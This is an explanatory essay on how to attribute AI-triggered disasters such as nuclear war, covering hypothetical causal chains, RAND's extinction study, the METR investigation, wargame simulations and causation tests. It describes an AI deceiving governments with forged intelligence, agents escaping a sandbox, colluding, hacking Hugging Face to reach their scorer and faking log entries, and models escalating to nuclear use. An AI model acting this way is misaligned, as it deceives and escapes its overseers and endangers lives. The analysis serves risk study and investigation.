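# Attributing a catastrophe to its cause when AI sets off a nuclear war or another non-AI disaster

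## The problem and four example chains

An AI-triggered catastrophe is a disaster that an AI system sets off but in which people die from something else. Nuclear war is the clearest example. Suppose the AI software in a country's missile-warning centre reports an attack that is not happening, and the country's leaders believe the report and launch a nuclear strike. People would die of blast, burns and radiation and, probably in much larger numbers, of hunger after smoke cut the world's harvests. The war would not have started without the software's error, so it is unclear whether to call it an AI catastrophe, a nuclear one, or both.

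"Both" is probably the right answer in ordinary speech, but much writing about global risk leaves little room for it. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, calling for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The word "other" implies that nuclear war is a separate risk from AI. In October 2026 Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* likewise reported a Lancet study as a warning about two dangers. But a few weeks earlier, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* included a nuclear war unleashed by AI among the ways researchers think AI might wipe out humanity. A reader could therefore count the false-alarm war under either AI or nuclear war, and a careless reader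 could count it under both.

### Four ways an AI system could start a nuclear war

Attribution depends heavily on how the war begins. This section uses four imagined cases, each ending in nuclear war between two states. They differ in what the AI does and where in the chain of events people make the decisions.

In the false-warning chain, a state runs its satellite and radar data through an AI model that looks for missile launches. One night the model reports several hundred missiles on their way from a rival, which has fired nothing. The duty officers have a few minutes in which to pass the report up or hold it back, and they pass it up. The head of state, with less time still, believes it and orders a launch. The rival, now truly under attack, fires back. So people decide at least twice before the first real missile flies, both times on a false report. This has come close to happening without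 modern AI: in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false alarm from Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recounts the episode and argues that AI changes the kind of ambiguity such an officer faces. When a model is opaque, analysts cannot easily trace how it arrived at an output, which leaves them less to go on if they want to doubt it. (How far states have actually put AI into their warning systems is a question of evidence, and a hard one.)

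In the instigation chain, an AI system deliberately deceives two governments, against the wishes of the company that operates it. It plants forged intercepts in one state's intelligence files and false sensor readings in the other's, until each government concludes that the other is about to strike and one launches first. Human beings again make the final decision, which may be reasonable given the evidence they have, but the AI system has fabricated that evidence. Nothing close to this has happened, though AI systems have gone beyond the limits their operators set. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped the closed environment in which the company was testing them and had hacked Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models.

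The crisis-advice chain starts with a real conflict between two nuclear-armed states, which have exchanged fire in a disputed strait. Each government consults AI programs that summarise the intelligence and rank the options. At each stage the programs rank a harsher option first: mobilise, sink the ships, bomb the airfields, and finally use a small nuclear weapon before the other side does. The leaders agree each time. They have days rather than minutes to decide, and the advice need not rest on false information. Attribution is awkward here because the crisis might have turned nuclear without the AI advice.

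Analysts have worried about a version of this for some time. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on a working group at RAND, an American policy research organisation, whose members imagined commanders launching strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had taken in wrong information. Such deference is usually explained by automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when it is uncertain or wrong. The Federation of American Scientists expects this bias to be strongest under time pressure and high stakes, but also describes operators who stop listening to a system after seeing it fail. So even if investigators know that commanders had an AI adviser, they can conclude very little about whether it influenced anyone's decision.

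The last example is the war-over-AI chain, in which no AI system malfunctions and perhaps none does anything at all. A state learns that its rival is close to finishing an AI system and fears that the system would give the rival a permanent military lead. It bombs the rival's data centres. The rival strikes back at the airbases, the fighting escalates, and one side uses nuclear weapons. The most important decision is the first one, to bomb the data centres, and leaders make it deliberately and with roughly accurate information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leaders who expect a rival to gain a lasting advantage may want to disrupt its AI infrastructure before that happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* puts this mechanism, in which AI raises the real or perceived stakes between great powers, under the same heading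 as automated systems that miscalculate and cause unintended escalation. Both mechanisms can cause or worsen a war, but they are very different explanations of why a particular war happened.

### Trigger, means and risk factor

The trigger of a catastrophe is the event that starts it. The means is what physically kills people. A risk factor is something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being the means.

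All four chains have the same means, nuclear weapons and the famine that follows, but different triggers. In the false-warning chain the trigger is a false report, and in the instigation chain it is a set of forgeries, both produced by an AI system. In the crisis-advice chain the trigger is arguably the exchange of fire at sea, which came before anyone consulted an AI system. In the war-over-AI chain it is an air raid that human leaders ordered. On the most natural reading, AI is a risk factor in the last two chains, not the trigger. The terms can overlap, since an unreliable warning system is a risk factor until the night it fails, when it produces the trigger.

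Specialists in nuclear and biological risk tend to see AI mainly as a risk factor. The Federation of American Scientists judges that AI is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm" and instead makes existing routes to harm faster and easier to take. Angela Kellett likewise argues in the Federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. *Converging Risks* allows that more capable systems may produce wholly new threats, though it mostly sets those aside. It also says that even when the initial trigger is a technical error, what follows is political and strategic, because each side is by then responding to what it has seen the other do. On that view, the false alarm in the false-warning chain explains when the war began better than it explains why the war did not stop.

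Sorting real scenarios into these categories takes judgement. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks each of six AI risks into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For war arising from an AI race, the hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment, and almost any event might set off the war. AI comes one step before the hazard in this case, so Chin calls the war a "second-order" risk, an unintended consequence of some earlier effect of AI. Chin concedes that deciding what to call a hazard is somewhat subjective. This matters because a reader who looked only at the hazards would miss AI's role in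 the war.

### RAND's study of AI acting through other means

RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is probably the fullest study of how AI could cause extinction through other means. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people already regard as existential threats. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would want to.

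The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Humans are too numerous and spread out to target directly. Fires in the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

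The other two means, pathogens and geoengineering, looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that someone could probably design a combination with nearly total lethality. The AI system would then still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be enough to cause extinction, though ordinary warming would not. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, the team could not rule out extinction by pathogen. The team also accepted geoengineering as a true extinction threat but found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect."

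Almost every number in this reasoning describes warheads, microbes or gases. The reasoning covers AI in a separate list of what an AI system would need: extinction as its objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers die. Separating the two is also useful for studying catastrophes that fall short of extinction. An analyst can take an estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill from nuclear research, because the death toll depends on the weapons and their targets and only loosely on what started the war. The analyst would still have to estimate the likelihood of the war from scratch, because that depends heavily on what might start it.

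RAND's routes from AI to nuclear use also match most of the four chains. The first, in The Sociable's account, is a government deliberately bringing AI into the nuclear decision chain, which fits the false-warning and crisis-advice cases. The second, which fits the instigation chain, is deception, either "soft" (messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary) or "hard" (manipulated technical data and signals). The third is an AI system taking unauthorised control of nuclear decisions, which is in some ways the easiest case to attribute because no human orders the launch. War over AI does not appear, which makes sense because the team set out to study what an AI system could do, and in that chain it need not do anything.

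None of the four wars would count as an extinction by RAND's standard, and Vermeer says that a global catastrophe short of extinction was not enough for the team's purposes. All four could meet a lower threshold, such as the several million deaths that Chin gives as an example of catastrophic harm.

The report drew a sharp reply from the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a group that campaigns on these risks. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that a very capable AI system would have no reason to confine itself to three means. According to the reply, the system would do better to take control first, which conquerors can usually do without killing many people. It could then cause extinction by any means, whenever it chose. The reply's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country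 of nine million. The example is weaker than it looks, because a German army was already fighting inside the country when the bombs fell. But the general point stands, and it shows a limit of analysing catastrophes by trigger and means. If an AI system governed the world and picked its weapon afterwards, hardly anyone would call the result a nuclear catastrophe or a pandemic. Attribution is much harder when AI contributes one step and people or other technologies contribute the rest.

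### Pathogens and power cuts

That happens outside nuclear war too, as in the biological case that Chin maps out. A malicious person designs a pathogen with the help of an AI design tool, then produces and releases it, and the disease kills millions. Here the means is the pathogen, and the human decision comes before the release, whereas in the false-warning chain it comes after the AI's error. The AI system has done only what its user wanted. One could call the result an AI catastrophe, a pandemic or a terrorist attack, and each name would suggest a different remedy. People have also carried out smaller attacks without AI. Chin cites the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others.

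The infrastructure example involves hardly any human decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. In RAND's scenario, AI exerts control over robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Suppose such a system cuts a region's electricity in midwinter and thousands die of cold and unsafe water. People have died of cold in some winter power cuts that had nothing to do with AI, and a coroner who recorded only the means would record these deaths the same way.

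### Five questions inside "what caused it?"

"What caused it?" can mean at least five different questions, and different people need the answers. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one question.

- Was the AI a cause at all? Investigators need to know, because they are looking for things to repair, and even a minor cause may be worth repairing. The usual first test is whether the war would have happened without it.
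- Was it the main cause? An insurer has to decide this when a policy covers one peril, say software failure, and excludes another, such as war.
- What share of the outcome was its own? Funders who divide money between AI safety and nuclear diplomacy want something like a proportion, because they are comparing how much danger each grant might remove.
- Who is to blame? This is a matter for courts, and for anyone else who has to judge the developer, the officers who passed on the warning or the leader who gave the order.
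- Which category does the event fall in? Forecasters need an answer whenever they bet on, or publish odds for, an "AI catastrophe" as distinct from a "nuclear" one. For them a resolution rule settles it, the text that says which events make a forecasting question come out yes or no.

These questions can have different answers for the same event. In the false-warning chain, an investigator could find that the war would not have happened without the model's error, while a court put most of the blame on a leader who ignored a procedure for checking the report, and neither would be mistaken. A forecaster might have to score the same war as a nuclear catastrophe and not an AI one, because the question's author classified deaths by weapon.

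The answers differ most in the war-over-AI chain. Without the AI programme there would have been no air raid, so AI is part of the cause. But a more reliable AI system would not have prevented the war, because the system never failed. Chin concludes that the useful measures against risks of this type have less to do with developing and deploying AI than with managing relations between states. A funder who read "AI was a cause" and spent all the money on making AI more reliable would leave those measures unfunded.

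## Establishing what happened

To establish whether an AI system caused a war, an investigator has to find out what the system reported, who saw the report, what those people believed, and what they would have done without the report. There may be records of the first three, but the investigator can only infer the fourth because it did not happen.

### AI in nuclear systems as of late 2026

No nuclear-armed state has published a full account of where it uses AI in its nuclear systems. American commanders have been open about wanting it. Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make sense of large amounts of data but should never make the nuclear decision. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a machine-learning model already processes early-warning satellite data before an officer reads the result, as the false-warning chain assumes.

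The evidence from conventional war is much better. The US-Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, though the New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets. The AI advisers in the crisis-advice chain do similar work. States that rely on such tools for conventional targeting would probably make some use of them in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival.

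There may already have been a near miss. *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report that a US analysis nearly led to war with China because it relied on false claims from an AI model. The account is second-hand and "nearly" is vague, so it is weak evidence of how close the two countries came. It still illustrates a problem for investigators, because a person wrote the analysis, and someone who read only the finished text might never learn that an AI model had supplied part of it.

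The United States, Britain and France committed themselves in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly passed a general resolution on military AI that December. Late in 2025 it passed another that called for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against the second resolution.

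The Biden-Xi statement covers only the launch decision, not the warnings, intelligence and advice that leaders rely on to make it. A human leader gives the launch order in all four example chains, so each war could happen without anyone breaking the promise. Proof that a human gave the order would rule out only a launch by an AI system acting alone. The statement also doesn't require either country to keep records. The Federation of American Scientists wants audit logs and independent review for AI systems that operate close to nuclear weapons.

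### How officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, learned that none of them had detected a launch, and called off the alarm.

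Investigators had excellent evidence. The computers were intact, the training scenario could be compared with the false attack, and the sensor sites had their own data. Senate investigators reported in 1980, and Congress's auditors in 1981. Accounts of what people did during the alarm are less reliable. Many include a phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. This alarm came in the morning, so the call was probably made in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused a different false alarm.

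In the 1983 alarm, the Oko satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the flare of rocket engines. There is therefore a good physical explanation for the false alarm, but the public evidence of what Petrov believed is mostly interviews he gave years later. He had not filled in the log during the alarm, and his superiors reprimanded him for it.

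Both times, officers had a second source of evidence that did not pass through the faulty component. AI could remove this safeguard without anyone intending it. If one model merges the satellite and radar data before a human sees either, an officer may have no independent evidence for checking the model's conclusion, and an investigator may later have the same problem.

In one respect, though, an AI model is easier to investigate than a duty officer like Petrov, whose decision can't be rerun. If somebody has kept the exact version of the model and the exact input, an investigator can run the model again and change the input piece by piece to find what set off the error.

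### Which records would answer which question

After a nuclear war, an investigator would probably have less than half the evidence the Senate had in 1980. The table lists what to look for and what would probably have happened to it.

| Question | Useful records | Likely problems after a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system report? | Raw sensor data; the model's exact version, inputs and outputs | Strikes on warning and command centres destroy local copies; an intruder may have altered them earlier |
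| Who saw it? | Access logs, recordings of conference calls, duty rosters | The same strikes destroy these too, and governments keep surviving copies secret |
| What did they believe? | Recordings, notes, messages, interviews | Many witnesses are dead; survivors may prefer to blame a machine |
| What would they have done without it? | War plans, past exercises, other intelligence on the desk, orders that predate the AI's output | Mostly secret, and never a direct answer |

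Some evidence would lie outside the countries at war. In the false-warning chain, a third country with its own infrared satellites could confirm that the rival had fired nothing. The worldwide network of seismic and other sensors that monitors for nuclear tests could help establish where the first weapons exploded. This evidence would prove that the warning was false, but not that an AI model had produced it or that the head of state believed it.

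The instigation chain would be harder to reconstruct, because some of the surviving records would be forgeries. An investigator would have to compare each intercept in a state's intelligence files with the original recording at the station that supposedly collected it. A forged intercept should have no original, unless the AI system had also tampered with the station's recordings.

When an AI advises a government during a crisis, a complete record of its recommendations might survive and still not show whether they caused the government's decision. If at noon the AI recommended bombing the airfields and at one the cabinet ordered it, the cabinet may have followed the advice or may have already decided that morning. The most valuable document would be a draft of the order dated before noon, which would suggest that the bombing was planned before the AI recommended it.

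If states went to war over AI, the evidence of the cause is in cabinet papers and in whatever intelligence the leaders had about the rival's AI programme. AI logs hardly matter in that case, so an investigator has a reason to keep several hypotheses open at the start rather than begin with the servers. Four researchers at RAND described six ways in which AI could lead to war, including preventive attacks, accidents and distorted advice, and concluded that none was likely to trigger a major war directly. They expect leaders to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight to hold. If they are right, the investigator should take seriously the possibility that AI made no difference, even after a war in which both sides used it heavily.

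### The school in Minab

It has been hard to establish what part AI played in the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, even though the strike was a far smaller disaster than a nuclear war and the attacker's records survived.

At least one US missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. According to the Associated Press (2026), an official said that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Israel denied involvement, and two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed the target with Israel's military beforehand. By 11 March, reports described a preliminary Pentagon finding that the United States was at fault and had probably used outdated targeting data.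 Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The best-supported claims are that the missile was American and that the data was old. CNN's sources said the military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a report carried by KEYT. The other claims depend more heavily on anonymous sources. Three of them told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a note identifying the building as a school had been missed and that the military's target databases had flaws. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to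 EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his belief is about how such strikes normally work, and it doesn't show how much the human relied on Maven.

AI's role is hard to establish partly because at least two different explanations fit all of these accounts. In the first, AI made little difference, because the site was already in the database as a naval base, an analyst without AI would have approved it, and Maven only passed on an old mistake. In the second, AI may have been decisive, because a team working at the old pace would have looked at recent imagery and seen a school, and the military's reliance on AI removed that check.

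The Pentagon presumably has records that could help distinguish between these explanations: the edit history of the target's entry, the time analysts spent on it, and how often analysts caught similar errors before they had Maven. CNN's sources also said that the alerts about old intelligence were inside the military's own target-development platform. So the software may have contained the warning people needed, in which case "over-reliance on AI" is an odd description of what went wrong. It is unclear whether an AI model generated the alerts. Some targeting experts want more automation, such as a program that compares each target with Google Maps and flags anomalies for a human.

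The public has not seen these records. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the war.

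Meanwhile, the story was already getting simpler as it spread. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in a partisan newsletter. According to the summary, officials involved in the review had named flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, but the headline mentioned only AI. A historian who had to rely on headlines because the Pentagon's files were lost would conclude that AI was the only cause, though the officials had not singled it out.

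### What logs can reveal about an AI system's motives

Nobody recorded what the analysts were thinking when they approved the Minab target. AI agents often do leave a partial record of their reasoning, because many language models write it out before they act. The best example of an investigation that used such a record is the one into the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators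 had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

Judging by the transcripts, most of the agents mainly wanted to learn about or gain access to the program that would score them, rather than steal the answers to their test. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 of them as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts (an agent could have several motives). The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent.

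The reasoning also showed that many agents falsely believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Their tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and they already had an illegitimate way to produce the right answers. They wanted to learn about the scorer because they expected this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. It would have been very hard to infer this belief from the agents' actions alone, much as it would be hard to understand the leader in the false-warning chain without knowing that the leader believed missiles were coming. The transcripts also contained evidence about whether agents knew they were doing wrong. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

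An agent's stated reasons are only evidence about what caused its actions, since it might produce a justification for something it was going to do anyway. The sorting was also rough, because METR did not have time to check it carefully and found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Those analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

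METR estimates that its records covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But better forgeries would be harder to find, so it is only mildly reassuring that METR found none in its sample. In the instigation chain, where an AI system has already deceived two governments, an investigator should expect it to have tampered with its own logs too.

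OpenAI also limited what METR could learn. It chose the dates, agreed the questions, and could redact non-public information, although METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in its report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR could not question it or run it again. The Decoder reports that METR's list for a fuller inquiry includes whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. METR could therefore say a fair amount about what the agents were trying to do but very little about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would try it, and a court or regulator would probably care more about why.

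### What simulated crises can and cannot show

Transcripts do not show what people would have done without the AI, which is the fourth question. Simulations can help in principle, because researchers can run the same crisis many times and change one thing.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed such study. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

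In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. (Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the two.)

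All-out nuclear war was rare. It resulted from a model's move three times, twice by accident. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace it with a more extreme one. The player knew when this had happened, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the software escalated both to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described its plan for the expanded campaign as "strictly limited" to military targets.

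Someone who had only the list of final moves would blame GPT-5.2 for choosing total war twice. This mistake is easy to make even with full records. Some footnotes in Payne's paper state that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war in these games, but the main text explains that it did not. In a real war, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a leader ordered a strike because missiles were launched.

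The headline figure of 95 percent is poor evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model playing to win had a reason to escalate. Twenty-one games is a small sample, as Payne acknowledges, and newer models have since replaced the ones that played. Payne's study also had no human comparison group. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, gave a US-China crisis to both language models and national security experts. It found the models significantly more aggressive but also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) widens the range of tests to cover proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

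Payne's design allows conclusions about cause inside the game. Researchers could replay GPT-5.2's turn without the accident and see whether total war still followed. They could also test whether a model's written reasoning drives its choices by editing the reasoning and checking whether the choice changes. Payne did not run this second test, but did make each model write its assessment before its decision, and found mixed signs that the reasoning drove the choices. Claude described a ceiling on its own escalation and kept to it. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly noted that its position was getting worse but still held back.

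The bigger gap is that the models in these games play the leaders, whereas in the crisis-advice chain they advise them. A model that would fire a nuclear weapon as leader may well recommend firing one as adviser, but the war depends on whether a frightened president accepts the recommendation. The closest experiment would run the same simulated crisis many times with teams of experienced officials, give a random half of the teams an AI adviser, and compare how often each half used nuclear weapons. That would measure the average effect of the advice on people who know they are in an exercise. An investigator of an actual war would still have to infer from that average whether the advice changed one particular cabinet's decision.

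## Testing whether the AI was a cause

The usual test of whether an AI system caused a war is whether the war would still have happened without the system's contribution. This test works in most cases, but it can give the wrong answer when more than one thing could have produced the outcome. That is a concern with nuclear weapons because designers deliberately build redundancy into warning and launch systems. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed better tests, but these are harder to use and have their own problems.

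### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, uses the but-for test, and Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, calls it the best test yet devised. According to Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, it has survived decades of criticism and still largely defines what legal systems mean by factual causation. Here, the test is used to decide whether this false report caused this war, given everything now known, rather than how likely such reports are to cause wars in general.

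The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its best-known theoretical basis in 1973. He ranked possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) by how closely they resemble the actual one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. "Without the report there would have been no war" is true if some world with neither the report nor the war is closer to ours than any world with the war but no report. In practice, this means keeping history as it was until just before the report, making the smallest change that removes it, and working out what would have happened next.

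When asking what would have happened without an event, Lewis did not allow reasoning backward to the event's own causes. Suppose a solar storm produced the false report and also cut the hotline to the rival's capital. If we imagine the report away but hold the past fixed, the storm still happens and the hotline still fails, so the report did not cause the failure. Reasoning backward would remove the storm along with the report, and would wrongly imply that the report caused the hotline to fail.

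The test is easy to apply to the false-warning chain. Suppose the rival's missiles were still in their silos, relations between the two states were just as bad, and the same officers were on duty, but the model had not produced its report. The officers would have had nothing to pass up, the head of state would not have ordered a launch, and no war would have started. So the report was a cause. The officers' decision to pass it up and the launch order were also causes, because the war would not have started if either had been missing. An event can have any number of but-for causes, and a later human decision doesn't stop an earlier error from being one.

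Some of the critics Weigand discusses complain that the test makes juries speculate about what might have happened instead of examining what did. Weigand replies that any court judging after the fact has to ask "what if", and that a plaintiff need only show that the answer is more likely than not. This reply is fair for a car crash but less reassuring for a nuclear crisis, where the court would have to speculate about what a dead president would have done. Other critics object that the test counts too many things as causes, including the invention of the missile. That is true but fairly harmless, as long as nobody takes "a cause" to mean "the cause".

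### Three sensors, all wrong

A worse problem is that the test can miss real causes. Imagine a state that launches whenever at least two of its three sensors report an attack. An AI model runs one sensor, and the other two are a radar and an older satellite. All three falsely report an attack, and the state launches.

Structural equations, which record how each event depends on others, make the problem exact. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

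- A = 1 if the AI-run sensor reports an attack
- R = 1 if the radar reports an attack
- S = 1 if the older satellite reports an attack
- L = 1 (the state launches) if A + R + S is at least 2; otherwise L = 0

The last equation runs in one direction only. Changing the reports can change the launch, but forcing a launch would not change the reports.

On the night of the launch, A, R and S are all 1, so the sum is 3 and L = 1. The but-for test for the AI-run sensor changes A to 0 and keeps R and S at 1. The sum is then 2, and the state still launches. The same happens when only R or only S is changed to 0. No sensor passes, so according to the test none of the false reports caused the launch, even though nothing else prompted it. This is called overdetermination, which means there is more than enough to produce the outcome, so removing one factor doesn't change it.

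Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because people have no clear intuitions about them. An investigator can't do that, and should first ask why three sensors were wrong on the same night. Three independent faults would be a remarkable coincidence, so perhaps a single AI model, M, processed the data for all of them. In that case A = M, R = M and S = M. Setting M to 0 then sets all three sensors to 0, and L falls to 0 as well, so the model is an ordinary but-for cause. A lot of apparent overdetermination would probably disappear if investigators checked whether the separate causes had a common cause.

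### The general who would have launched anyway

In preemption, one factor causes an outcome that another factor would have caused otherwise. Suppose that in the false-warning chain, a general also has the means to launch and has decided to do so at four in the morning. The false report arrives at three, the head of state believes it and launches, and the general never acts. Without the report, the general would have started a nuclear war an hour later. The report therefore fails the but-for test, even though it caused the launch.

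Lewis's 1973 theory can handle some cases like this. Under that theory, one event causes another if a chain of but-for steps connects them, even if the last event does not depend on the first. Suppose the general hears the alarm at 3:02 and abandons her plan for good, and the head of state gives the order at 3:06. By then there is no backup, so the war depends on the order. The order depends on the report, so the report counts as a cause of the war.

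A problem arises if the general keeps her plan until she sees that a war has begun. She would then still launch at four without the order, or even if the missiles vanished in mid-flight. The war doesn't depend on any step between it and the report, so no chain of dependence connects them. Philosophers call this late preemption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preemption as the biggest difficulty for Lewis's theory.

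### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause if and only if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it.

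Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translated this into structural equations. For the AI-run sensor the steps are:

1. Pick a set of conditions that includes the AI's report and that really held. A = 1 and R = 1 will do.
2. Check that the set is sufficient. With A and R both 1, the sum is at least 2 whatever the older satellite reports, so the state launches.
3. Take the AI's report out and check again. R = 1 alone is not sufficient, because the sum could be as low as 1.

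The AI's report is therefore a cause, and the same steps show that the reports from the radar and the older satellite are causes too. NESS succeeds here because it lets the tester leave the surplus report out of the set, which the but-for test does not allow.

The general needs a model that shows how each possible launch would come about. Let F = 1 if there is a false report and G = 1 if the general plans to launch. E is the early launch at three, D is the delayed launch at four, and N is nuclear war:

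- E = F
- D = 1 if G = 1 and E = 0; otherwise D = 0
- N = 1 if E = 1 or D = 1; otherwise N = 0

In the actual case, F, G, E and N are 1 and D is 0. The report is sufficient for the early launch, which is sufficient for war on its own, so under NESS the report caused the war by way of E. The general's plan is not a cause, because it could have led to war only through D, which never happened. Both results are what most people would want.

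*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements a version of the test in a logic-programming language.

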